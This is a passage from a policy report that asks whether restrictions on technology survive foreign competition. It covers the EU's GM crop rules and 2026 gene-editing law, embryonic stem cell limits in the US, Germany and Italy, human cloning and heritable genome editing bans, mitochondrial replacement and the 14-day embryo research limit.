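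Europe's example has not stopped the technology from spreading. Bernauer warned in 2003 that the transatlantic conflict could reduce investment and send modified crops into decline. But AgriBusiness Global reports that China increased its area of modified crops by 79% in 2025, and that Ghana began to grow a modified cowpea.

### The court ruling on gene editing

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, sometimes by a single letter, and need not leave any foreign gene behind. Breeders had long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and EU law exempted these methods. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued in court that the exemption did not cover newer methods such as gene editing.

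In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed, ruling that methods of causing mutations that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 fell under the rules for genetically modified organisms. A plant with one deliberate edit therefore needed the same authorisation as transgenic maize, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations could be sold as an ordinary variety. *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques* explains that even small experiments with edited plants then required the same permits as those with transgenic plants.

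The ruling widened the restriction in practice without a vote by legislators. In November 2019 the member states asked the Commission for a study of the problem. In its 2021 study, the Commission concluded that the existing law did not suit such plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a new one.

### The 2026 law

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. The member states adopted it in the Council on 21 April 2026, and Parliament approved it without amendments on 17 June. The European Commission says the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

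The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders have altered by editing their DNA or by adding DNA from a plant that could be crossed with them. It divides these plants into two categories.

Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. A breeder may insert or replace up to 20 letters of DNA at a time, or delete any number, with at most three such changes in each stretch that codes for a protein. A longer sequence is allowed if it comes from a plant that breeders could cross with the crop and if it does not break up an existing gene in a new way. A plant may have up to 20 changes in total for each copy of its basic genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may have up to 120.

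Officials check that a plant meets these criteria, but they don't assess its risks as they would for a transgenic crop. A plant that passes is exempt from the rules on modified organisms, and governments can no longer use the 2015 directive to ban it. Bags of its seed must be labeled, but food made from it doesn't have to be, and organic farmers aren't allowed to use it.

All other plants covered by the law belong to category 2. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation, labels and tracing, and governments can ban farmers from growing them. The law eases some of these requirements, for example by letting EFSA ask for less data when a change is simple. A plant edited to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide always belongs in category 2, however small the edit.

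| Kind of plant | Authorisation and risk assessment | Label on food | National bans on growing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgenic | Required | Required | Allowed | Kept |
| Edited, category 1 | Not required | Not required | Not allowed under the 2015 directive | Narrowed from July 2028 |
| Edited, category 2 | Required, with some flexibility | Required | Allowed | Largely kept |

The 0.1% tolerance in feed means that, by a strict standard, even the rules for transgenic crops have not survived intact. But the tolerance is a small exception for imports, and the restriction on growing these crops became stricter in 2015.

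### How far competition explains the change

Supporters of the new law cited competition. The law is meant to improve the competitiveness of European farming and food "at Union and world level". ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) lists a level playing field for European firms and less dependence on foreign supplies among the law's goals. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, said Europe had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

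Less restrictive competitors were also closer to the EU than before. England loosened its rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, after Britain left the EU, and field trials there increased. *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering*, by Testbiotech, a group that campaigns for strict rules, counted only about 60 authorised trials of such plants in the EU since 2016.

But if competition were the main reason, the EU would probably have relaxed its rules for transgenic crops first. Foreign farmers already grow them on 216 million hectares, whereas edited crops have barely reached the market. In a 2026 report, associations of non-modified food producers found a wide gap between the industry's expectations and actual sales, according to AgroSpectrum Asia. Those associations have an interest in saying so, but even the law's supporters mostly described future benefits. The EU also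 excluded from category 1 the two traits that foreign growers use most, resistance to weedkillers and to insects. According to the law, there is no sign that the rules for transgenic crops need to change.

The difficulty of detecting edits explains this pattern better. Laboratories can generally identify a transgenic crop by its foreign DNA. But if an edit has produced a sequence that could also occur naturally, no test can show how the sequence arose, as a network of EU laboratories stressed in 2023. Port inspectors could not tell wheat edited in this way from ordinary wheat, and would have to rely on the exporter's word.

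If officials can't keep out products that break the rule, it hardly restrains foreign exporters, but it still binds European breeders, because officials can visit them and check their records. The rule then works much like a production ban, and European farmers face the disadvantage that British pig farmers faced when Danish farmers could still use sow stalls. Competition and detection are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because undetectable edits would have opened the home market to rivals whether or not the EU changed its law.

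Scientific advice gave legislators a reason to treat the two kinds of plant differently. The law relies on EFSA's opinions, including those of 2020 and 2022, which supported requiring less data for some edited plants. It also follows EFSA's warning that rearranged genes can create new hazards, and keeps many plants with such genes out of category 1. But governments kept transgenic crops out of their fields even though EFSA had repeatedly found them as safe as conventional ones, so favourable advice was not enough by itself.

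Edited plants had broad support from European business, which transgenic crops had lacked. Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural cooperatives, called the law a "landmark decision". ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from across the European food chain welcomed it. This fits Bernauer's explanation of the 1990s, when the food industry was divided and the restriction held.

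Foreign governments had much less influence on the result. In March 2026 Canadian officials objected to excluding weedkiller-tolerant and insect-resistant plants from category 1, according to Global Affairs Canada (2026). They asked whether the EU had considered exempting imports, since the exclusions seemed to concern risks from growing the plants. The Commission replied that the rule would also cover imports, and three months later Parliament adopted it unchanged.

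## Does losing research reverse a research limit? Embryonic stem cells

Europe kept its rules on genetically modified crops after losing most of its field trials and BASF's plant science headquarters. But those rules mainly concern farming and food, and the lost research was a side effect. If losing research can reverse a restriction, it should be most likely to do so when the restriction covers only research.

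In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. The limit lasted until March 2009, after Bush had left office, even though American research fell behind for about three years before largely recovering. Germany passed a stricter law in 2002 and Italy did in 2004, and both countries still ban scientists from making new stem cells from embryos.

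An embryonic stem cell can divide indefinitely and develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Biologists use these cells to study early development and disease, and hope to grow replacement tissue from them. The cells come from embryos a few days old, usually left over from fertility treatment, and removing them destroys the embryo. Opponents regard this as killing a human being. Supporters reply that clinics would discard the embryos anyway, and that the research may save lives. Once removed, the cells can multiply for years as a "line" that laboratories share, so a scientist can study them without destroying another embryo. All three governments treated making a line differently from using one.

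### Three restrictions

Since 1995 Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the yearly funding bill for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The amendment forbids federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, therefore used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The Clinton administration decided that NIH could still pay for work on a stem cell line if someone else had paid to make it. The administration invited applications in August 2000 but left office before making any grants.

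Bush put those applications on hold. On 9 August 2001 he announced that federal money could support research only on lines that already existed, which turned out to mean 21 lines, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, a comparison of American and British policy. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that most of these lines were of little use for treating patients because mouse cells had contaminated them. Scientists could use private or state money to study any line, but only if they kept that work physically separate from federally funded research.

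The policy was looser than what came before, because no federal grant had ever funded this research. It was a restriction only compared with Clinton's plan, which scientists had expected to go ahead.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 banned making embryonic stem cell lines. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 also banned importing them, except for lines made from leftover embryos before 1 January 2002. The cut-off meant that German demand could not lead anyone abroad to destroy an embryo. Importing a line without approval is punishable by up to three years in prison, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*. In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off to 1 May 2007.

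Italy's Law 40 of 2004 banned research on embryos, including making stem cell lines. It also limited fertility clinics to three embryos per treatment and required them to implant every one, so that none would be left over. Sources disagree about whether Italian scientists could work with existing lines. Furman and colleagues list Italy among the countries that forbade it, while the policy researcher Aaron Levine reports that Italian scientists could use lines from abroad.

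| | Making new lines | Using existing lines |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001 to 2009 | Legal, but without federal money | Federal money only for lines made before 9 August 2001 |
| Germany, from 2002 | Banned | Imported lines made before the cut-off date, with official approval |
| Italy, from 2004 | Banned | Accounts differ |

The restrictions in Germany and Italy formally put much more research at risk than those in the United States, where a rich university could carry on with its own money. But federal money paid for 63% of American academic research, so most universities would have found it hard to manage without it.

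### How much research was lost?

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, compared each country's output in embryonic stem cell research with its output in other fields. He collected 1,112 research papers that cited Thomson's 1998 discovery and 1,951 that cited the discovery of RNA interference, a much less controversial way of switching genes off that also dates from 1998. For a broader comparison, he used 50 other highly cited papers from that year and the roughly 19,000 papers that cited them. He assigned each paper to the country of its corresponding author.

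By 2006, American scientists had produced 36% of the stem cell papers, compared with 47% of those on RNA interference and 46% of the broader set. Singapore's share of stem cell papers was 8.8 times its share of the broader set, and Israel's was 6.5 times. Both governments allowed and funded the research.

Nine of the 16 countries Levine compared did significantly better or worse in stem cells than in the broader set. Germany and Italy were not among the nine, although their laws were stricter than the American policy. Italy's law, however, was only two years old when the data ended. Japan and France fell behind in both stem cells and RNA interference, so something other than stem cell policy was probably holding them back. Levine thought long political arguments and uncertainty about the rules were more typical of the lagging countries than any particular kind of rule.

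Comparing countries can also make old differences look like effects of a new law. A country with a strict law may have done less of this kind of research even before passing it.

Furman and colleagues dealt with this problem by following the same fields over time. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list NIH published in June 2001, and 51 early papers on RNA interference. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each group in each year up to 2007. The ratio of American to foreign citations might fall in both fields because other countries were investing more in science, but a larger fall in stem cells would suggest that the policy had an effect.

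Dividing the stem cell ratio by the RNA interference ratio gives, roughly, the share of expected American work that appeared. That share was about 0.41 for 2002 and 2003, a shortfall of 59%, and 0.71 for 2004 to 2007, a shortfall of 29%. By 2007, American output could no longer be distinguished from the expected level. The estimated shortfall over the whole period was 35% to 40%.

American output had already fallen by about half in 2001. That is too early for a policy announced in August to be the cause, because Furman and colleagues estimate that a paper appears six months to a year after the project starts. They suggest that scientists held back because they didn't know what the new president would do. Some of the loss may therefore have come from uncertainty, as Levine suspected, rather than from the limit itself.

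### How American scientists recovered

Rich universities recovered first. Stem cell work at the top 25 American universities averaged about 33% below the expected level, compared with 46% at other institutions, but it recovered almost completely from 2004 onward. Harvard set up a stem cell institute that year and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Some Harvard professors ran two laboratories, one for federally funded work and one for everything else.

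Other scientists found partners abroad. A biologist in Ohio, for example, could contribute to work on a new stem cell line in Israel without moving there. Papers written only by Americans fell most sharply, while papers Americans wrote with foreigners dropped in 2001 and then showed no further effect.

These studies count papers, so they don't measure how many people emigrated. The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen, who left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. He announced that he was leaving before Bush announced the policy, so his move was also a response to uncertainty.

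### Why the studies disagree

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States*, found that the policy had no significant overall effect on American embryonic stem cell research between 2001 and 2010. After a brief lag in the early 2000s, the research kept pace with other stem cell and genetic research. They also found that the policy encouraged more collaboration with countries that had looser rules, and that it encouraged state funding, which concentrated the work in a few states.

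This result is closer to Furman and colleagues' than it sounds, because both studies found an early lag followed by a recovery. Vakili and colleagues followed the field for three more years, so a short dip matters less in their total. The choice of comparison may also matter. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cell research with adult and animal stem cell research, American work lagged only in 2002 and 2003. But the American share of adult and animal stem cell research also began to fall in 2003. Scientists moved easily between the two fields, so the policy may have affected both, and comparing them could hide part of the loss.

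Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, disagree more sharply. They found that the American share of stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of papers on RNA interference, their comparison field, fell from 47% to 34%. Levine and Furman et al. used the same comparison field, so the choice of field can't explain the difference in results.

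Much of the difference between the studies' results comes from what they counted as stem cell research. Levine counted papers that cited early discoveries, including papers in related fields, as did Furman and colleagues. Moon and Cho searched for papers about human embryonic stem cells and found only 993. Their baseline was also weak, because few such papers existed before 2002 and their first period included 2001, when American output had already dropped.

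Moon and Cho also looked separately at papers on making new lines, work that federal money could not support. The American share of these papers fell from 25% in the first period to 14% in 2002 to 2005, while its share of papers on how stem cells turn into other tissues rose from 25% to 32%. They conclude that the United States "almost lost its competence" in making lines. That conclusion is too strong, because the percentages fit just two American contributions out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second. The American share for the whole period up to 2008 was 24%, so it must have recovered after 2005.

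The American limit therefore probably caused a short-lived loss of research, mostly at universities that depended on federal money and in work to create new lines, but it did not drive the field out of the country.

### What ended the American limit

The timing suggests that lost research did not bring the limit down. American output was furthest below the expected level around 2003, yet Bush won re-election in 2004 with the limit still in place. Congress voted to loosen it in 2006 and 2007, but he vetoed both bills, and supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. American research had largely recovered by the time President Barack Obama lifted the limit on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office.

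The change of president explains the timing much better. Bush had set the limit himself, so his successor could remove it without a vote in Congress. The limit would probably have ended in 2009 even if Obama had lost, because his Republican opponent, John McCain, had also voted to loosen it.

Foreign competition did feature in the argument. When he signed the order, Obama warned that some of the best American scientists were leaving for countries that would pay for their work. A few years earlier, the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk had announced stem cell lines matched to individual patients, which alarmed American scientists about their own country's rules. His results turned out to be fraudulent. The episode supports Swire's point that a perceived race can create pressure even if the race isn't real, but the pressure did not persuade Bush to change the policy.

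Patients' groups probably did more than foreign rivals to build the majorities in Congress. People with diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries, and their families, would have wanted treatments just as much if no other country had been doing the research. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, also spoke out for the research, which made it easier for Republicans to break with Bush.

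California's role is harder to judge. In November 2004 its voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, to be spent over about ten years, or roughly $300 million a year. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. The vote showed that the research was popular in the most populous state, but it may have eased the pressure on Washington because scientists in California needed federal money less.

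California's money came too late to start the recovery. Lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007, and New Jersey, the first state to pay for research projects, did so only in December 2005. Furman and colleagues found that American output was already rising in 2004, so private donors and foreign partners must have mattered more at that stage.

Competition may have influenced the states more than the president. Louisiana, South Dakota, Kansas and Nebraska restricted the research, while many states with strong biology departments paid for it. Furman and colleagues note that states whose scientists were well placed to build on Thomson's discovery generally did not pass strict laws. This fits the idea that governments avoid restrictions that would lose them research, but it could also just reflect each state's politics, since religious conservatives had more influence in Louisiana than in Massachusetts.

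### Why Germany's limit lasted

Competition clearly changed Germany's law once. By 2008 scientists elsewhere were using newer, cleaner lines, while German scientists had to work with lines from before 2002. The New Atlantis reports that parliament moved the cut-off date to keep German scientists internationally competitive. Parliament also removed the threat of prosecution for Germans who used newer lines while working abroad.

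The change was small compared with what scientists had asked for. In 2006 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic research, had proposed abolishing the cut-off date. Parliament kept a cut-off date and the ban on making stem cell lines. In this report's terms, Parliament narrowed the restriction, and it hasn't moved the date again.

Imported stem cell lines probably protected the German ban, just as imported soya protected Europe's ban on growing modified crops. German biologists could do most kinds of research with lines from Israel or the United States, so they had less reason to leave or to demand that Germany make its own. Collaboration also helped protect the ban. Moon and Cho found that Germany contributed about as much to papers on making new lines as Sweden, where the work was legal, because German scientists did this work with foreign partners.

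The memory of Nazi medical crimes also made many Germans wary of any research that treats some human lives as expendable. Germany's two large churches and many Greens opposed the use of embryos, so the ban did not depend on one party or leader. In 2021 the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, called for allowing research on leftover embryos, but the ban remained.

### Stem cells without embryos

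In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and his colleagues in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. These "induced pluripotent" stem cells can come from adult skin, so making them doesn't require destroying an embryo.

A country gives up less by restricting a technology when a substitute like this exists. A German or Italian scientist could now do much of the same research legally, and had less to gain by moving to a country with looser rules. The change took years, though. Germany loosened its law only a few months after the first human results, and the United States lifted its funding limit the year after that, so reprogrammed cells did not prevent either decision. They do help explain why there was less pressure for further changes afterwards.

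Reprogrammed cells also haven't fully replaced embryonic ones. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) argues that scientists still need embryonic cells as the standard for checking reprogrammed ones. It also points to late-stage trials of treatments made from embryonic stem cells for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy. ISSCR represents people who work with these cells, but the trials show that embryonic stem cells are not obsolete.

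### The rules in 2026

Obama's order let federal money support research on lines made after August 2001, and NIH approved the first of them in December 2009. The order did not affect the Dickey-Wicker amendment, and in August 2010 a federal judge ruled that the amendment also forbade the new grants. The ruling briefly stopped them, but an appeals court disagreed with it the following year.

The amendment is still in force as section 508 of the spending law for fiscal year 2026, according to NIH's *Notice of Legislative Mandates in Effect for FY 2026* (2026). An American scientist may therefore use federal money to study a stem cell line but not to make one. The amendment has outlasted Bush's restriction by many years, under presidents and Congresses of both parties. It hinders researchers less, because once somebody has made a line with private money, many federally funded laboratories can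 use it.

In January 2026 the government tightened the rules again. NIH stopped reviewing new lines while it considered whether other kinds of cell could replace embryonic ones (NIH 2026). Scientists can still use federal money to study the 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. NIH said that it had approved no new lines since December 2023, and that its spending on embryonic stem cells had levelled off since 2019 while spending on reprogrammed cells was growing.

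The substitute thus gave officials a reason to restrict the research again, even though other countries still allowed it. NIH did not rely on science alone, since it also stopped funding research on tissue from aborted fetuses. FASEB (2026), a coalition of 20 American scientific societies, asked NIH to resume reviewing new lines. ISSCR warned that limiting access to the cells could slow progress towards treatments. Nearly half of the world's clinical trials using products made from the cells were in the United States at the time, which suggests that the earlier limit did the country little lasting harm.

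In Italy, the courts changed Law 40. In 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit and the duty to implant every embryo at once, because they could endanger women's health. Clinics could again have embryos left over, but scientists still could not use them. Adelina Parrillo, an Italian woman who wanted to donate five frozen embryos to research, took her case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2015. The following year, the Constitutional Court declined to overturn the research ban and left the matter to parliament, which has kept the ban.

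## Do widely shared bans survive a few permissive countries? Cloning and genome editing

American and German biologists who faced limits on embryonic stem cells could find looser rules in many other countries, but far fewer countries would let a scientist clone a child or change genes that the child will pass on. If Magnuson is right that laws drift towards the middle, bans this common should be hard to overturn. But the work needs only a laboratory, a fertility clinic and a willing couple, so one permissive country could undermine the bans everywhere else.

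Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. One scientist has made gene-edited children, and his government jailed him and then tightened its law.

### Two kinds of cloning

To clone an animal, a scientist takes the nucleus out of an egg and puts in the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. In reproductive cloning, scientists implant the embryo in a womb, where it may become a baby. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo after a few days and never implant it.

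In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, issued a declaration against human reproductive cloning that year. The Council of Europe followed in 1998 with a protocol that binds only the countries that ratify it. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it by 2017.

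Many countries also passed their own laws. Britain rushed through a ban in late 2001, after a judge ruled that its embryo law did not cover cloned embryos because no sperm had fertilised them. Langlois points out that most cloning laws have a similar weakness, because they name the method used to make Dolly and so don't cover newer ones.

The United States has no federal ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw both reproductive and research cloning, but the Senate could not agree on research cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes the result as a patchwork of state laws and federal funding rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission.

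*Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against human cloning, reported formal bans in about 46 countries, less than a quarter of the total. Policies on research cloning varied more. France, Germany and Canada banned it, while Britain authorised it in January 2001. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of thirty countries, found no two with identical cloning rules.

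### Why the treaty failed

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning. Governments agreed that nobody should clone a child, but they spent four years arguing about research cloning. Some feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve research cloning. The Bush administration pushed for a ban on both, but countries that wanted to do the research refused.

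In 2005, the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning insofar as it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life, and each government can decide what that covers. The declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and said it would make no difference to British research, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

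UNESCO tried again in 2008. Its working group first recommended a treaty, then more discussion, then a treaty again. Germany had helped propose a treaty in 2001 but considered one premature in 2010, and UNESCO dropped the idea in 2011. By 2015 its members were more favourable to a ban, but Langlois found no practical progress two years later.

Competition played some part in research cloning. Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws* reported that permissive countries often saw the United States' lag as great news, and that Britain was investing heavily. But the treaty's failure was not due to any government hoping to profit from cloned babies.

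### Why nobody has cloned a child

Cloning is still dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that cloning other animals was inefficient and often led to abnormal development. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two live babies from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. A similar record in humans would mean many failed pregnancies for each child. Langlois notes that people on both sides of the ethical argument mostly agree that it would be wrong to try cloning a person under these conditions.

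There is also little demand for human cloning. Most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm, and parents who have lost a child would get a genetic twin, not the same person. A scientist who tried it would risk losing a job, grants and the chance to publish. In 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a UFO religion, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced DNA evidence.

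A country that allowed reproductive cloning would therefore gain almost nothing. In the game with two jurisdictions, the lax one got 4 points because business moved there. With cloning, there is so little business to attract that the lax country's payoff would be barely above the 3 points it would get by also restricting. Even a small domestic benefit from a ban would then make restricting the better choice.

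Animal cloning supports this explanation. It is legal in many places, and scientists have cloned cats, goats, cows, horses, pigs and rabbits. Some owners pay for clones of pets and polo ponies, but these ventures have generally brought in little revenue, according to a 2025 summary by the Center for Genetics and Society. Most farmers breed their animals in other ways. A technology can be feasible and legal and still not spread, so the absence of human clones is weak evidence that bans can withstand competition.

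### Gene-edited children in China

Heritable genome editing offers more, because parents could in theory have a child without a disease that runs in the family. Doctors already use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to treat patients with sickle cell disease, but those patients don't pass the changes on to their children. If a scientist edits an embryo, the change can reach every cell, including the future child's eggs or sperm.

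A 2020 survey of 106 countries found that 70 banned heritable editing outright and five banned it with possible exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The center, which opposes heritable editing, helped carry out the survey. Far fewer countries had rules on editing embryos only for laboratory research. Twenty-three banned it, four of them with exceptions, and 11 explicitly permitted it.

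In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from infecting his children.

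He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Chinese guidelines had already forbidden what he did, but no criminal law specifically covered it. A 2021 amendment made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025).

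China treated He's work as a crime. If governments had been eager to compete, China could have built on his work, and others might have loosened their rules to catch up. South Africa also pulled back in August 2025, when its research ethics council removed a disputed section on heritable editing from its guidelines, according to a newsletter from the Center for Genetics and Society (2025).

Scientific opinion was less settled than the condemnation of He suggested. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of the 2018 summit where He spoke as saying that the risks were too great for clinical trials "at this time", but that scientists should start working out a responsible path towards them. Unlike an objection to altering future generations, an objection based on safety may weaken as the methods improve.

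International oversight is still weak. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and recommended reviewing it after three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

### Companies looking for a permissive country

American scientists may edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, but they can't lawfully use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Since 2015 Congress has used a condition on the FDA's yearly funding to stop the agency from considering trials in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, opposed a plan by House Democrats to drop the condition, which they restored within weeks.

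Several American companies have since shown interest in making gene-edited babies. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025), in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was working towards creating one. Its backers included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Long said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company was looking at other places to do the research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, denied having found a couple to take part, and said the company would first do enough research to show the method was safe.

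Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Jewish World Review. It was unclear whether the trials would have involved embryos or adults. The company closed in late 2025, and a New York rival, Manhattan Genomics, closed a few months later. The companies blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which was still testing its technology on cells in September 2026, according to Stein (2026), *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

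These companies have tried or at least considered working in countries with looser rules, but none has announced a birth. Moving abroad doesn't solve the technical problems. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a test can miss a serious error elsewhere in the embryo.

Restrictions may also follow a company abroad. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that licenses important CRISPR methods, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in humans, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). In May 2025 an international group of scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on such changes, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body, supported the call. Companies that treat existing patients have little to gain from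 embryo editing and could suffer if a scandal turned the public against gene editing in general.

Few patients need embryo editing, either. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that such couples would account for fewer than a dozen American births a year. There may be up to 200 couples in India who would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa who would be certain to pass on sickle cell mutations.

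Enhancement could create a much larger market. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that preventing disease offered little benefit and that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby". *Techno-natalism*, an article on reproductive technology, argues that countries that embrace such methods will probably gain geopolitical advantages if the methods prove safe and effective. Many experts doubt that editing could do much for a trait as complex as intelligence. But if it could, permissive countries would have far more to gain, and the ban would face competitive pressure that it hasn't faced so far.

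Domestic politics could also change the American rule. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration might relax it, because the administration favoured both deregulation and fertility treatment. The ban was still in place in September 2026.

### An exception for mitochondrial disease

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, and children inherit it from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, or from a newly fertilised egg, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass on the donor's mitochondria.

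Britain legalised the technique in 2015 for women at risk of having a child with serious mitochondrial disease. Congress adopted the funding condition that bars it in the United States the same year. American researchers hoped to prevent diseases that affect 1,000 to 4,000 American births a year, according to *Why Democrats reopened the debate about germline gene editing* (2019).

John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, got around American law by having his team transfer a patient's embryo to her womb in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules against it. The patient, a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal brain disease, had a boy in 2016. The next year the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece have since used similar methods to treat infertility.

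Britain moved more slowly. Its regulator approves each case separately, and doctors in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that seven women had given birth to eight children. The children had either no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA or levels the doctors thought were too low to cause disease.

One family got a treatment in Mexico that they could not have had in the United States, and Britain has helped a small number of its own patients. Congress did not change American law in response to either, even though Britain is a close scientific rival and had a ten-year head start. Australia followed Britain in 2022 by legalising mitochondrial donation under licence, but kept its ban on other heritable changes. Australia had no industry to win back from Britain, so its decision looks more like copying a tested law than responding to competition.

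Britain also still bans heritable editing of nuclear DNA. Its exception for one disease narrowed the rule against heritable genetic changes but has not led to a general repeal.

### The 14-day limit

British law has allowed research on human embryos since 1990, but scientists must stop after 14 days, or earlier if the "primitive streak" appears. This faint line marks the start of the body's layout, and an embryo rarely splits into twins after the line forms. Most countries that permit embryo research adopted the same limit.

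For about 25 years the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the limit. No American federal law required the New York team to stop, so the norm held even where a privately funded laboratory could legally have continued.

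Pressure to change the limit then grew quickly. In 2021 ISSCR, the international stem cell society, removed longer experiments from its list of forbidden work. Its guidelines now allow specialist review of these experiments where they have public support and local law permits them. The Dutch Health Council recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's embryo research regulator did the same in 2024. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days so that researchers could study how the neural tube closes and organs begin to form. Britain's legal limit is still 14 days, and Parliament would have to change the law to extend it.

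Scientific opportunity explains these proposals much better than foreign competition does. The calls for change began when scientists became able to reach the limit, and no rival country had drawn researchers away by allowing longer experiments. The council did warn in a June 2026 briefing that failing to update British embryo law could erode the country's "competitive edge", but that warning also covered fertility treatment and several other technologies. Its case for a 30-day limit rested on better fertility treatment, fewer miscarriages and a better understanding of developmental conditions.

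Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questioned whether the limit had ever been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she argued that it had hardly restricted scientists until they became able to break it, and that those now promising medical benefits stood to gain most from a longer limit. Her criticism also applies to other long-lasting bans, because a rule against something nobody can yet do may survive for decades without much real support.

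## Can a government go back when costs rise? Nuclear phaseouts

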